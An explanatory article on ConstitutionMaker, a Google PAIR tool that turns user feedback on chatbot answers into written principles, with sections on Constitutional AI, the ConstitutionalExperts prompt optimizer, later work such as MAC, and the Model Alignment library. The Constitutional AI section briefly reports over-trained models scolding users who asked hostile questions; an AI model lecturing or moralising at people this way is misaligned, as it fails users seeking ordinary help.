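# ConstitutionMaker: turning feedback on a chatbot into written principles

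## Why people need help writing principles for a chatbot

ConstitutionMaker is a web tool for writing the rules a chatbot follows. The user talks to the chatbot and praises, criticizes or edits its answers, and the tool turns each reaction into a principle, a plain-language rule such as "Limit responses to 20 words". Together the principles make up the chatbot's constitution. Petridis, Donsbach and six colleagues, all at Google, introduced the tool in an October preprint, *ConstitutionMaker* (2023). They published it the following March at the conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI) in Greenville, South Carolina (dblp, *29th IUI 2024*, 2024).

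ConstitutionMaker came out of People + AI Research (PAIR), a group that Google launched in 2017. Michael Terry, the paper's last author, co-led PAIR with Lucas Dixon in May 2023, when they reviewed its recent work in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023). Much of that work was for people who build things with language models by writing instructions in ordinary English. Dixon and Terry described these people as "essentially programming without using a programming language". PAIR had already made one tool for them, PromptMaker, and contributed to another, MakerSuite.

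### Prompts, fine-tuning and lost corrections

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. A chatbot's prompt usually starts with a description of how the bot should behave, followed by the conversation so far, and the model processes all of it again at every turn. The easiest way to change the bot is therefore to change this text. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. For instance, someone who wants a model to turn complaints into rules can write a few complaints, each with a suitable rule beside it, then add a new complaint and leave the rule blank. The model continues the pattern by writing the missing rule.

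To fine-tune a model, a developer collects examples of the behavior they want and trains the model further on them, which adjusts the numbers inside it that determine its output. The new behavior then needs no instruction in the prompt and tends to be more robust. But collecting a dataset and running the training is a lot of work for someone who only wants a small change, such as a bot that doesn't use bullet points.

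Most people correct a chatbot by telling it what it did wrong. Suppose a user asks a music bot about a genre, gets a lecture, and replies that it should first have asked about their tastes. That reply becomes part of the prompt, so the bot will often behave better for the rest of the chat. But the model itself hasn't changed, and the next chat starts from a fresh prompt, so the lecture comes back. Petridis and colleagues started from this problem in 2023, when users of ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to repeat their corrections in each new conversation. Users also had to know that they could correct the bot this way, and to phrase the correction effectively.

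Consumer chatbots have since closed part of this gap. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates ChatGPT's first memory feature to April 2024, and since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats without the user having to say "remember this". ChatGPT still does not always keep to users' preferences, though its score on OpenAI's own measure of this rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Users can also write custom instructions, which apply to every new conversation until the user changes them, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026).

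These features apply only to one person's account, though. Someone designing a travel bot for strangers needs rules that work for all of them, and needs to see those rules and edit them individually. Users also have to write custom instructions themselves, which is the hard part.

### Constitutional AI

PAIR got the idea of steering a model with a written list of principles from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on tens of thousands of human labels. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Bai and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but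 replaced those for harm with short lists of principles and a model's judgments.

In the first stage, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful, which meant it would help with almost anything, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then follows a pre-written instruction to point out what was harmful in its answer, and writes that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Following another instruction to remove the harmful content, it rewrites the answer to advise against the idea. Each pair of critique and revision instructions counts as a principle. The researchers wrote 16 of them and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, which they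 fixed with few-shot examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. A bad critique did little damage because the training used only the revision. ConstitutionMaker bases the rule on the stated reason, so errors in that reason matter more.

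The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, the two answers labeled A and B, and one principle drawn from a second set of 16. One of these principles favors the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers take the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter and normalize it, so the label for A is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) and reflects how close the choice was. This worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. The labels, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model that can score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

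Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback. Some of that difference probably comes from a change in the instructions. These workers had been asked to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had tended to favor evasion. Models trained too much began to scold, or to tell people who had asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

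Petridis and colleagues describe only the first stage of Constitutional AI, which they summarize as rewriting the answers that violate a principle. The original procedure revises every answer to a prompt meant to provoke harmful responses, and the second stage, reinforcement learning, accounts for much of the improvement. The omission matters little for their purposes because ConstitutionMaker uses neither stage and instead puts the principles in the chatbot's prompt, without any training.

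This means a principle can affect the very next answer and the user can reword or delete it a minute later, but it also makes the principle weaker. Petridis and colleagues concede that a good set of principles is often not enough to steer a model robustly, and that the model may stop applying older principles as the list grows. They leave fine-tuning on users' principles to future work.

The two projects also differ in who writes the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs themselves, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should eventually redo them (later projects have asked members of the public). With ConstitutionMaker, whoever is building the bot writes the principles, and it was not obvious that these people could do it well.

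### What eight professionals found difficult

The team ran a formative study, a small early study used to shape a design. Eight professionals at a large technology company, two designers and six software engineers, attended a one-hour workshop. All had experience with prompting. Each picked a chatbot to build and spent 25 minutes writing principles for it in an early version of ConstitutionMaker that lacked the later features for turning feedback into principles. The group then discussed what had been hard.

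Participants described two difficult steps in writing a principle. The first was putting a reaction into words. People could tell at once whether they liked an answer but had trouble saying why. The second was turning the complaint into an instruction. One participant's feedback was "I don't like how the chatbot didn't introduce itself". Another person would understand this, but it doesn't tell a model whether to introduce itself once or at every turn, or what to include in the introduction. Participants found that principles worked better when they specified what should happen and when, in this case by telling the bot to introduce itself at the start of the conversation and explain what it can help with. Helping users get from a first reaction to a specific, clearly written principle became the design goal that most shaped the tool.

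Some participants got stuck before either step because they found it hard to imagine how the model's answers could be better. Given only a short description of its role, the model could already hold a convincing conversation. Participants thought its answers were passable, though not perfect, and saw no glaring errors to object to. The team therefore showed several candidate answers at each turn, on the theory that people can compare answers more easily than they can invent a better one.

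The remaining goal was to make testing easier. As their lists of principles grew, participants wanted to check that individual principles were working at particular points in the conversation. The early version only let them restart the conversation from the beginning, and they could not switch off a single principle to see what changed.

This is thin evidence, as is usual for a formative study. Eight colleagues from one company reported on their experience after less than half an hour of writing, and nobody measured how good their principles were. But the participants already wrote prompts, and most were engineers, so if they found it hard to turn feedback into principles, newcomers would presumably find it no easier.

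### The kinds of principles people wanted

Petridis and colleagues collected 79 principles from the workshop and follow-up sessions, written for bots that included a chemistry tutor, a travel agent, a show recommender and the game master of a role-playing game. They sorted the principles first by when they apply. Unconditional principles apply at every turn, while conditional ones apply only when some condition holds.

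| Type of principle | What it sets or depends on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional | The bot's personality | "Act grumpy all the time" |
| Unconditional | A guardrail on content | "Don't talk about anything but planning a vacation" |
| Unconditional | The form of answers | "Limit responses to 20 words" |
| Conditional | The whole conversation so far | "Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected" |
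| Conditional | The user's latest message | If the user mentions what cuisine they ate last night, recommend another |
| Conditional | What the bot is about to do | "When providing a list of suggestions, use free text rather than bullet points" |

Conditional principles also differ in how many turns they take to carry out. "Before recommending a restaurant, ask the user for their location" takes one turn, while a travel bot's principle, "Ask questions one-by-one to get an idea of their preferences," takes several. The game master's author wanted players to face small obstacles whenever they attempted something and never succeed on the first try, so the bot has to block the first attempt and keep track of it in order to allow success later.

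Petridis and colleagues give examples of these types but don't count them, so we can't tell whether most of the 79 were closer to the grumpy bot or to the game master. That would be useful to know because the two make very different demands. Anyone can check a 20-word limit by looking at one answer. A conditional principle is closer to a line of code, with a test and an action, except that the model has to judge whether the test has been met. The itinerary principle in the table does not define "all the information", so the model has to guess what a human travel agent would have a fair idea of.

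The classification also helps explain why the second step was so hard. A user who dislikes an answer is reacting to one moment in one conversation. To write a principle, they have to decide whether the objection always applies and, if not, what in a conversation should trigger it. The complaint about the missing introduction doesn't include this information.

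## How ConstitutionMaker turns feedback into principles, and how users fared

The finished tool shows three answers at every turn, instead of the one shown in the early version from the formative study. Users can respond to each answer with kudos, a critique or a rewrite. The tool turns each of these into a draft principle, so users rarely have to write one from scratch, though they still can.

### One turn of a conversation

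The user first names the bot and describes its purpose in a box labeled "Capabilities". Each time the user sends the bot a message, ConstitutionMaker builds a prompt from the description, the current list of principles and the conversation up to and including the new message. The tool then displays a language model's top three continuations as candidate answers. Petridis and colleagues don't name the model and say only that it takes prompts in the same way as GPT-3 or PaLM. When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the tool drops the oldest turns until the rest fits.

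When a user likes an answer and clicks kudos, ConstitutionMaker sends the answer to the model in a separate few-shot prompt, and the model suggests three possible rationales for why the answer is good. The user picks one or types their own. The model then turns the rationale into a principle using a second few-shot prompt, which includes the conversation to help the model write a specific rule with a condition attached. The user can edit the principle, which becomes part of the prompt for every later answer.

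Critique works the same way, but with reasons why the answer is bad. Immediately after adding the principle, the tool also generates three new answers so the user can see whether the critique made a difference.

With Rewrite, the user edits the answer directly instead of choosing from a menu of reasons, and the tool sends the original and edited answers to the model. The prompt has the model write a "thought" about how the two answers differ, then a principle based on that thought. Petridis and colleagues added this reasoning step because earlier versions without it were worse at capturing the difference. Rewriting takes the most work from the user and leaves the model to infer why they made the change. Participants found it a bit cumbersome.

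To test a principle, the user rewinds the conversation. The tool deletes everything after the chosen point and generates three new answers with the principle in place. This is much quicker than starting again, but it is a weak test of a principle that came from kudos. At least one of the three earlier answers already had the quality the user praised, so seeing it again doesn't show that the principle caused it. The quality would have to appear more often than before, and three answers are too few to establish that.

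### From a complaint about Japan to a principle

One participant in the later user study was working on VacationBot, a travel planner, and told it they planned to spend a week in Japan. The bot immediately replied with a full seven-day itinerary. The participant wrote in a critique that the response "does not take into account the user's interests".

This complaint doesn't specify what the bot should do. The bot didn't know the user's interests, so it could have guessed them, offered several itineraries or asked. The model wrote a principle that the bot should ask about a user's interests before giving an itinerary whenever the user mentions a location. The principle adds the trigger and the action missing from the complaint, and it applies to any destination, not just Japan. The participant was happy with it and said the tool was "putting it into words a little bit better than I could".

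The model also made choices that nobody asked for. The principle covers interests but not budget or dates. Taken literally, it could make the bot ask about interests again each time the user names another city. A user who reads the draft carefully can fix this, and even an imperfect draft gives them something to work from. Another participant described a generated principle as about "50% of the way there" and was glad to finish it.

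### What 14 professionals thought of it

Petridis and colleagues recruited 14 people at a large technology company, including designers, software engineers, data scientists and user researchers. All had written at least a few prompts before. In this within-subjects study, each participant spent 20 minutes writing principles with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a simpler baseline, which showed one answer at a time and had no kudos, critique or rewrite. Both versions allowed rewinding.

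Each participant worked on VacationBot with one version and on FoodBot, a meal planner, with the other. The researchers varied the order of the versions and the pairing of bots with versions, so that neither practice nor an easier bot would favor one version. Afterwards participants rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | ConstitutionMaker | Baseline | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
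| Their principles could guide the bot effectively | 5.79 | 4.0 | .007 |
| Turning feedback into principles was easy | 5.86 | 3.93 | .006 |
| They could write principles quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | .004 |
| Thinking of principles took hard mental work (lower is better) | 3.0 | 5.21 | .002 |

On a fifth question, whether participants could think of more diverse principles, the difference was not significant (p = .06). Twelve of the 14 preferred ConstitutionMaker overall.

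The differences in the table are large for a 7-point scale, and they are good evidence that people found the tool easier to use, which users can judge for themselves. The ratings don't establish whether the principles guided the bot, because they record only what participants believed. Petridis and colleagues did not count how often either bot followed its principles or ask other people to try the finished bots.

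Participants said that the bot followed their ConstitutionMaker principles better when they rewound the conversation. But the tool shows three answers at a time, which could give that impression even if the principles were no better. If a bot follows a principle 60% of the time, and its answers are independent, at least one of three will follow it about 94% of the time. Someone who looks for the best of three answers will tend to think well of the bot, but a traveler who later uses the finished bot gets only one answer.

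The comparison also can't show which part of the tool helped, since the baseline lacked both the extra answers and the feedback features. Participants credited both. One asked VacationBot for hikes for a family with two young children, and only one of the three answers mentioned that its hikes suited children. She gave that answer kudos, which led to a principle about using information the user had already provided. With the baseline, she said, "I don't know what I'm missing". Testing a third version, with three answers but no help in writing principles, would have separated the two effects.

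The suggested rationales helped another participant, who disliked an answer but couldn't say why until he read them. He had asked FoodBot which of several pizzerias had the best thin crust, and the bot named one. He chose the criticism that the bot had left out the other pizzerias, and the revised answers compared the crusts at each. Petridis and colleagues interpret this as helping him move from an intuition to a considered judgment, but the suggestion may also have given him a reason he hadn't had. He called it "one of many potential reasons", and choosing a different one would have produced a different rule.

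### More principles, mostly from praise

Participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles with ConstitutionMaker and 4.42 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had encouraged them to write at least ten for each bot, but told them to include only principles that would benefit future users. The target makes the higher count harder to interpret, because it partly reflects how easily people could fill a quota, and a longer list is not necessarily better.

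Of the 95 principles that participants created with ConstitutionMaker, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques and 13 from rewrites. They wrote the other 14 by hand. For kudos, they picked a suggested rationale 37 times and wrote their own three times. For critiques, they wrote their own more often (20 times) than they picked a suggestion (eight times).

Petridis and colleagues don't explain this difference. One plausible reason is that what people praise is in the answer, where the model can find and describe it. A complaint is often about something missing, like the question VacationBot didn't ask about Japan, and an answer could have included many things. People may also care less about the exact reason when they are pleased. The model supplied both the reason and the first draft of the rule for 45 of the 95 principles. For these, the user chose an answer, chose a rationale and approved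 the result.

Participants using the baseline mostly wrote a principle when the bot did something wrong. One said the bot doesn't need a rule "if it's already doing the right thing". With ConstitutionMaker, participants usually looked over the three answers, gave kudos to the best one if it had a quality their list of principles didn't yet cover, and critiqued only when they disliked all three.

Later research gives some support to both habits. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues drew up 60 requirements for three kinds of assistant, including a trip advisor, and compared models' behavior with and without each requirement in the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so some principles from kudos are probably redundant. But when developers moved to a newer version of the same model, large drops in compliance were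 almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so writing down what a bot already does well can protect that behavior when the model is updated.

The benefit probably depends on the type of principle. Yang and colleagues found that models guessed formatting requirements 70.7% of the time, but conditional ones, such as warning about the weather, only 22.9% of the time. Principles like the one about Japan are therefore more likely to be worth including than one asking for a short summary at the top.

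### How principles went wrong

Praising a bot sometimes made it worse. One participant asked VacationBot to help narrow down some vacation options, and it responded with questions, although no principle required it to. The participant liked that the bot was gathering information, but chose a rationale that praised it only for asking about budget. The resulting principle was "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and from then on the bot asked only about budget. Petridis and colleagues attribute such over-specified principles to giving feedback on single turns instead of whole conversations, and report that they were rare.

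Participants more often wrote principles that were too vague when using the baseline. One told FoodBot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", but wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before writing a meal plan. Vague principles often had no effect on the bot, which frustrated participants. They found it easier to play the bot's user in the baseline because fewer controls interrupted the chat. Petridis and colleagues think this led participants to write principles the way they would talk to the bot, and suggest that a future tool could respond to a vague principle by asking for detail, such as which follow-up questions the bot should ask.

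This contrast between vague handwritten principles and specific generated ones rests on examples. Nobody rated the specificity of all the principles from both versions.

Participants wrote contradictory principles with both versions of ConstitutionMaker. One participant using the baseline asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote a principle requiring at least ten recommendations. Later he asked the bot which option it recommended, and it listed the good points of all of them. He wanted a single choice, so he wrote another principle telling the bot to give only one recommendation when asked for one. The bot then alternated between the two principles.

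Each principle made sense at the time. The participant wanted a long list while he was browsing and one answer when he was ready to decide, but the first principle had no condition for when it applied. One participant suggested going through a whole conversation as a user before writing any principles, so that the writer would encounter both situations first. Petridis and colleagues propose having a language model compare the principles in pairs and point out conflicts. This would take little compute for lists of this size, since seven principles make only 21 pairs.

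Evidence from newer models suggests that such a check would work fairly well, but that it has to be a separate step. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictions to instructions for tasks such as writing emails and making plans. When asked whether the instructions conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When it was simply given the conflicting instructions to carry out, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. The tool also needs to warn the designer, because a traveler chatting with VacationBot didn't write its principles and can't change them.

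Models follow long lists of principles less reliably, even when no two principles conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. More recent models have the same problem with longer lists. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as required words and an exact number of paragraphs. The models followed all the rules in 59% to 94% of essays with 10 rules, 9% to 31% with 40, and close to zero with 80 for every model.

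Some of that decline is expected because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all 10 about 60% of the time and all 80 less than 2% of the time. The weakest model in the test came close to these rates. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest at 10 rules, satisfied all of them in 94% of essays. At the same rate per rule, it would have satisfied all 80 in about 60% of essays, but it never did, so the longer list must also have made it worse at following individual rules.

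The lists in the ConstitutionMaker study had about seven principles each, fewer than any list Eliav tested. But they came from 20 minutes of work on a single bot, and a tool that makes principles easy to add will tend to produce longer lists. Participants already found it hard to see how their principles fit together. One wanted to lay out the conversation as a diagram with "forks in the road", where the bot's next step depends on the user's reply. Another thought it odd to write a sentence about the length of answers when a slider would do.

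## Learning principles from labelled data: ConstitutionalExperts and the released software

With ConstitutionMaker, a person has to notice what is wrong with an answer and judge whether a new principle has fixed it. A program can do both if it has enough examples with known correct answers. *ConstitutionalExperts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) used such examples to learn principles for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is hate speech. The paper appeared in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. Three of its five authors had also worked on ConstitutionMaker.

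A principle in this setting describes when a label applies, for instance that a comment threatens violence towards a whole group of people. The prompt lists the principles for each label and asks the model which label fits best. The correct answers then show whether a change to the principles helped, which the ConstitutionMaker study never measured. But this only works where a correct answer exists. Nobody has a table of right and wrong replies to someone planning a week in Japan. (Inverse Constitutional AI, which the next section covers, infers principles from people's choices between answers.)

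### F1, embeddings and clusters

Petridis and colleagues measure success with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision (P) and recall (R). For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful comments that the model flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and the model flags 80 comments, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. A model that flagged nothing would classify 90% of the comments correctly, but its F1 would be zero.

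An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat each list as a point in space, a cluster is a group of points that lie close together. The k-means algorithm divides the points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

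### How the method learns an Expert

ConstitutionalExperts first divides the training examples into two or three clusters, choosing whichever number separates them better. It then learns a separate prompt, called an Expert, for each cluster:

1. Start with three simple prompts.
2. Use each prompt to label training examples, and sample up to three that it gets wrong.
3. Have a larger model explain each mistake and propose two edits. Each edit adds, revises or deletes one principle.
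4. Test the edited prompts on separate validation examples and keep the best three.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds.

Each round can produce 18 new prompts (3 prompts × 3 mistakes × 2 edits), and testing them all on every validation example would take a lot of computation. The method reduces the testing with a selection procedure from ProTeGi, an earlier prompt optimizer from Microsoft. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) treats prompts like slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler wants to find the best machines in as few pulls as possible. The procedure repeatedly tests the prompt p with the highest value of Q(p) + c√(log t / N(p)), where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has been tested on, t is the current step, and c is a constant. The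 first term favors prompts that have scored well, and the second favors those with few tests.

The program computes an embedding for each new comment and sends the comment to the Expert with the nearest cluster center. Machine-learning researchers call this a mixture of experts.

The explanation in step 3 serves the same purpose as a critique in ConstitutionMaker, but a model writes it and nobody checks it. A poor explanation does little harm because the resulting prompt will probably score badly and be discarded. But each edit responds to a single mistake, and Petridis and colleagues warn that it may be too specific or erase something useful from an earlier version. Some ConstitutionMaker principles were too specific for a similar reason.

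### Learning to recognize hate speech

ETHOS is a dataset of about 1,000 online comments, each labelled for whether it contains hate speech. In one example from Petridis and colleagues, the first prompt contains little more than a circular definition of hateful comments, and it scores an F1 of 0.79.

The second version adds threats of violence against a whole group, and the F1 score stays at 0.79. The third adds hate speech against an individual, and the score rises to 0.81. The fourth expands the description of harmless comments, and the score doesn't change. The fifth specifies that hatred of a group means hatred based on protected characteristics such as race or religion, and the score rises to 0.85.

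Petridis and colleagues write that each edit brought a small improvement, but to two decimal places the score rose at only two of the four steps. The last and largest rise followed changes to both the hateful and the harmless descriptions, so we can't tell which change mattered. One of the final principles still uses the term "hate speech" without defining it.

Anyone familiar with hate-speech policies could have written the final version in a few minutes, which makes the example easy to trust but leaves unclear how much the training added. Petridis and colleagues compared the method with a short generic prompt, which scored 0.77 on ETHOS, but not with principles written by a knowledgeable person.

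### The test on six datasets

In January 2024, Petridis and colleagues ran the main test on six datasets with two possible labels each, using two of Google's PaLM 2 models. Text-bison classified the examples, and the larger text-unicorn wrote the explanations and edits.

They compared ConstitutionalExperts with two other prompt optimizers. ProTeGi also has a model describe what is wrong with a prompt, but then lets it rewrite the prompt freely. PromptBreeder, which Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, evolves a population of prompts. It compares two at a time and replaces the worse one with an altered copy of the better one. A model alters the copy by following written instructions, which PromptBreeder also evolves. They also compared ConstitutionalExperts with LoRA, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set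 of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged.

| Dataset and task | ConstitutionalExperts | Better rival optimizer | Relative gain | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parl-S: toxic comments written to evade filters | 0.71 | 0.64 (ProTeGi) | 10.9% | 0.95 |
| Parl-M: the same, within conversations | 0.67 | 0.49 (PromptBreeder) | 36.7% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI: prompts that violate content policies | 0.86 | 0.83 (ProTeGi) | 3.6% | 0.85 |
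| ETHOS: hate speech | 0.86 | 0.84 (ProTeGi) | 2.4% | 0.75 |
| Liar: false political statements | 0.74 | 0.68 (PromptBreeder) | 8.8% | 0.73 |
| Sarcasm: sarcastic tweets in Arabic | 0.65 | 0.63 (ProTeGi) | 3.2% | 0.61 |

Petridis and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.9%, the mean of the six relative gains. More than half of it comes from Parl-M, and the average gain on the other five datasets is about 5.8%. On Parl-M, ProTeGi had its worst result (0.45), and a simple prompt with eight worked examples scored 0.52, better than either rival method.

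The 10.9% lead also comes from comparing ConstitutionalExperts with clustering to rivals without it. The lead is 8.7% when no method uses clustering and 7.3% when all of them do. Part of the 7.3% lead is due to clustering lowering the rivals' scores on Liar, where PromptBreeder fell from 0.68 to 0.56 while ConstitutionalExperts stayed at 0.74. The lead shrinks to about 3.9% against the best rival score on each dataset, with or without clustering, though picking the best of four scores favors the rivals.

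For the main comparison, Petridis and colleagues report p = 0.016 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across datasets. ConstitutionalExperts won on all six datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1/64, or 0.016, which is the smallest one-sided p-value that six datasets allow. The method won consistently, but the p-value would have been the same if every win had been tiny.

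The advantage shrinks with a better classifier. When Petridis and colleagues repeated the test with text-unicorn also doing the classifying, the 8.7% lead without clustering fell to about 4.4% by the same calculation. This lead again comes entirely from Parl-M. On the other five datasets, ConstitutionalExperts trails the better rival by about half a percent on average. Plain prompts also caught up, and on Liar a prompt with eight examples scored 0.74, the same as ConstitutionalExperts.

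### Whether the clusters and the principles earn their keep

Clustering is the least convincing part of the method. It improved ConstitutionalExperts by an average of 2.0% with the smaller classifier. With the larger one, it lowered the score on Parl-M from 0.84 to 0.78 and slightly lowered the average over all six datasets.

The clusters are barely separate. A silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one, and ranges from close to 0 when clusters overlap to close to 1 when they are distinct. On five of the six datasets, the better of the two settings scored between 0.02 and 0.06. On the sixth, sarcasm, it scored 0.20, but clustering raised F1 by only 0.01.

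Overlapping clusters could still be useful, and the two Parl-M Experts learned different things, one covering sexually explicit speech and the other sarcasm and insults. But Petridis and colleagues did not try dividing the examples at random, which would have shown whether the benefit came from grouping them by meaning.

The comparison with LoRA has a similar problem. ConstitutionalExperts scored higher on four of six datasets, and Petridis and colleagues take this to suggest that readable prompts need not perform worse than fine-tuning. But two of those margins are only 0.01, while LoRA scored 0.24 higher on Parl-S and 0.17 higher on Parl-M, and its average over the six datasets is higher (0.79 against 0.75). People wrote the Parl messages to get past a classifier, and their tricks may be easier to learn from examples than to describe in a few sentences. On ETHOS, LoRA did worse than the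 generic prompt, possibly because about 600 training comments were too few.

The learned principles are at least easier to read than PromptBreeder's prompts. Its best prompt for spotting policy violations begins with advice to "say a word such as Google or hey Apple". The 2024 test may not have shown PromptBreeder at its best, though, as it did worse there than the generic prompt. Fernando and colleagues had reported that it scored 89% on ETHOS with a larger PaLM 2 model, compared with 80% for a handwritten prompt. The two results use different models and may use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable.

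Readable principles can still contradict one another. The best ConstitutionalExperts prompt for Liar lists statements that are true but misleading under "No" and statements that are "true but misleading in a different context" under "Yes", without specifying which contexts count. Nothing in the method forces this contradiction to be resolved as long as the prompt scores well, and Petridis and colleagues suggest having a model clean up such principles during training. They also observed that the classifier favored whichever label came first in the prompt, so a rule's effect depends partly on where it appears.

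### MAC and other work from 2026

These results come from models that are several generations old. Prompt optimization can still help newer models, but unevenly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimization runs on chess puzzles with eight models. After optimization, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it, but some other runs found no prompt better than the original, and no optimizer was best in every case.

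The closest successor to ConstitutionalExperts is *MAC* (Multi-Agent Constitution Learning), which appeared in March 2026. In it, Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) taught models to mark private information in legal, medical and financial documents. What counts as private differs between these fields, and labeled examples are scarce.

MAC divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. It starts with an empty constitution. The first agent marks the private phrases in a batch of eight documents, and a program lists the phrases it missed or marked wrongly. The second agent decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Depending on the decision, a third agent writes a new rule or a fourth revises an existing one. MAC then processes the same batch again and keeps the change only if F1 has risen. It also checks the constitution on separate validation documents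 from time to time and returns the version that did best on them.

MAC addresses two weaknesses that Petridis and colleagues identified in their own method. It bases each edit on a sample of errors from a whole batch instead of a single mistake, and the agents that write rules can see which earlier changes failed.

Thareja and colleagues compared MAC with two newer prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPRO, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. MAC scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and field. With the largest model, it scored 0.67 on legal documents, against 0.50 for the better of the other two. The scores were 0.46 against 0.29 in finance and 0.27 against 0.21 in healthcare. The constitutions contained nine rules on average, close to the number in the ConstitutionMaker study.

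The test set for each field had only 16 documents, and the scores appear to vary a lot. In a further experiment, Thareja and colleagues added retrieved examples to the learned constitutions and also reported scores without them. For healthcare and the largest model, the score without examples was 0.16, not 0.27, and they don't explain the difference. The lower score would put MAC behind both rivals.

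They also say that MAC performs comparably to fine-tuning without changing the model. They tested this only on legal documents with the smallest model, where MAC scored 0.36 and ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0.57. A variant called MAC+ reached 0.59, but it fine-tunes the agents.

Thareja and colleagues neither test nor cite ConstitutionalExperts, which learned principles two years earlier by adding, revising and deleting them one at a time. They don't test ProTeGi either, so there is no direct evidence that four specialized agents do better than the simpler method.

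Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined rules with fine-tuning in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They learned a rulebook from labeled documents, used it to guide a large model's explanations, and then trained a small model on those explanations. In a test on predicting hospital readmissions, a prompt without the rulebook had an F1 score, averaged over both labels, of 0.52. Adding the rulebook raised this to 0.60, and the fully trained small model reached 0.65. But the small model classifies without the rulebook in its prompt, so editing a rule has no effect until the model is trained again.

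### The Model Alignment library

Google released software for both of PAIR's methods as the open-source Model Alignment library. Mullins (2024) announced it on October 23, 2024, in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*. Developers can use the library with Google's Gemini models or a language model of their choice.

One half of the library follows ConstitutionMaker, with functions for kudos, critiques and rewrites. PAIR's *Model Alignment*, the library's documentation, gives an example in which a model lists cutting paper, cloth and hair as three uses for scissors. The developer complains that none of them is creative. The library turns this complaint into the principle "Include at least one creative use for the item", and a second model call rewrites the prompt to include it. The next list includes paper snowflakes.

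The library can also change existing principles, which the original tool left to the user. It can use feedback to add a principle, update a related one or delete one that the feedback contradicts. This could have helped the VacationBot user whose two rules about the number of recommendations conflicted. The first rule only needed a condition, so deleting it would have been a mistake. A developer would have to check whether the library had added the condition.

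The other half of the released software learns classification prompts from labeled data. As in the 2024 experiment, it uses three mistakes, makes two edits for each, and keeps three prompts by default. However, its default score is accuracy, which can reward a classifier for ignoring a rare label. PAIR describes no clustering step, so the user gets one Expert. Judging by the results with the larger PaLM 2 model, this probably doesn't hurt performance much.

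### Refining a prompt without principles

The library also lets a model rewrite the prompt directly from the feedback, without writing a principle first. This takes one model call instead of two. PAIR notes that it leaves no explicit list of principles that could help people understand what a prompt is for or reuse its rules elsewhere.

In November 2024, Hawker (2024) introduced "Refine prompt" in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Google's documentation describes the feature as based on the library's direct workflow. Google renamed Vertex AI Studio to Agent Studio on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

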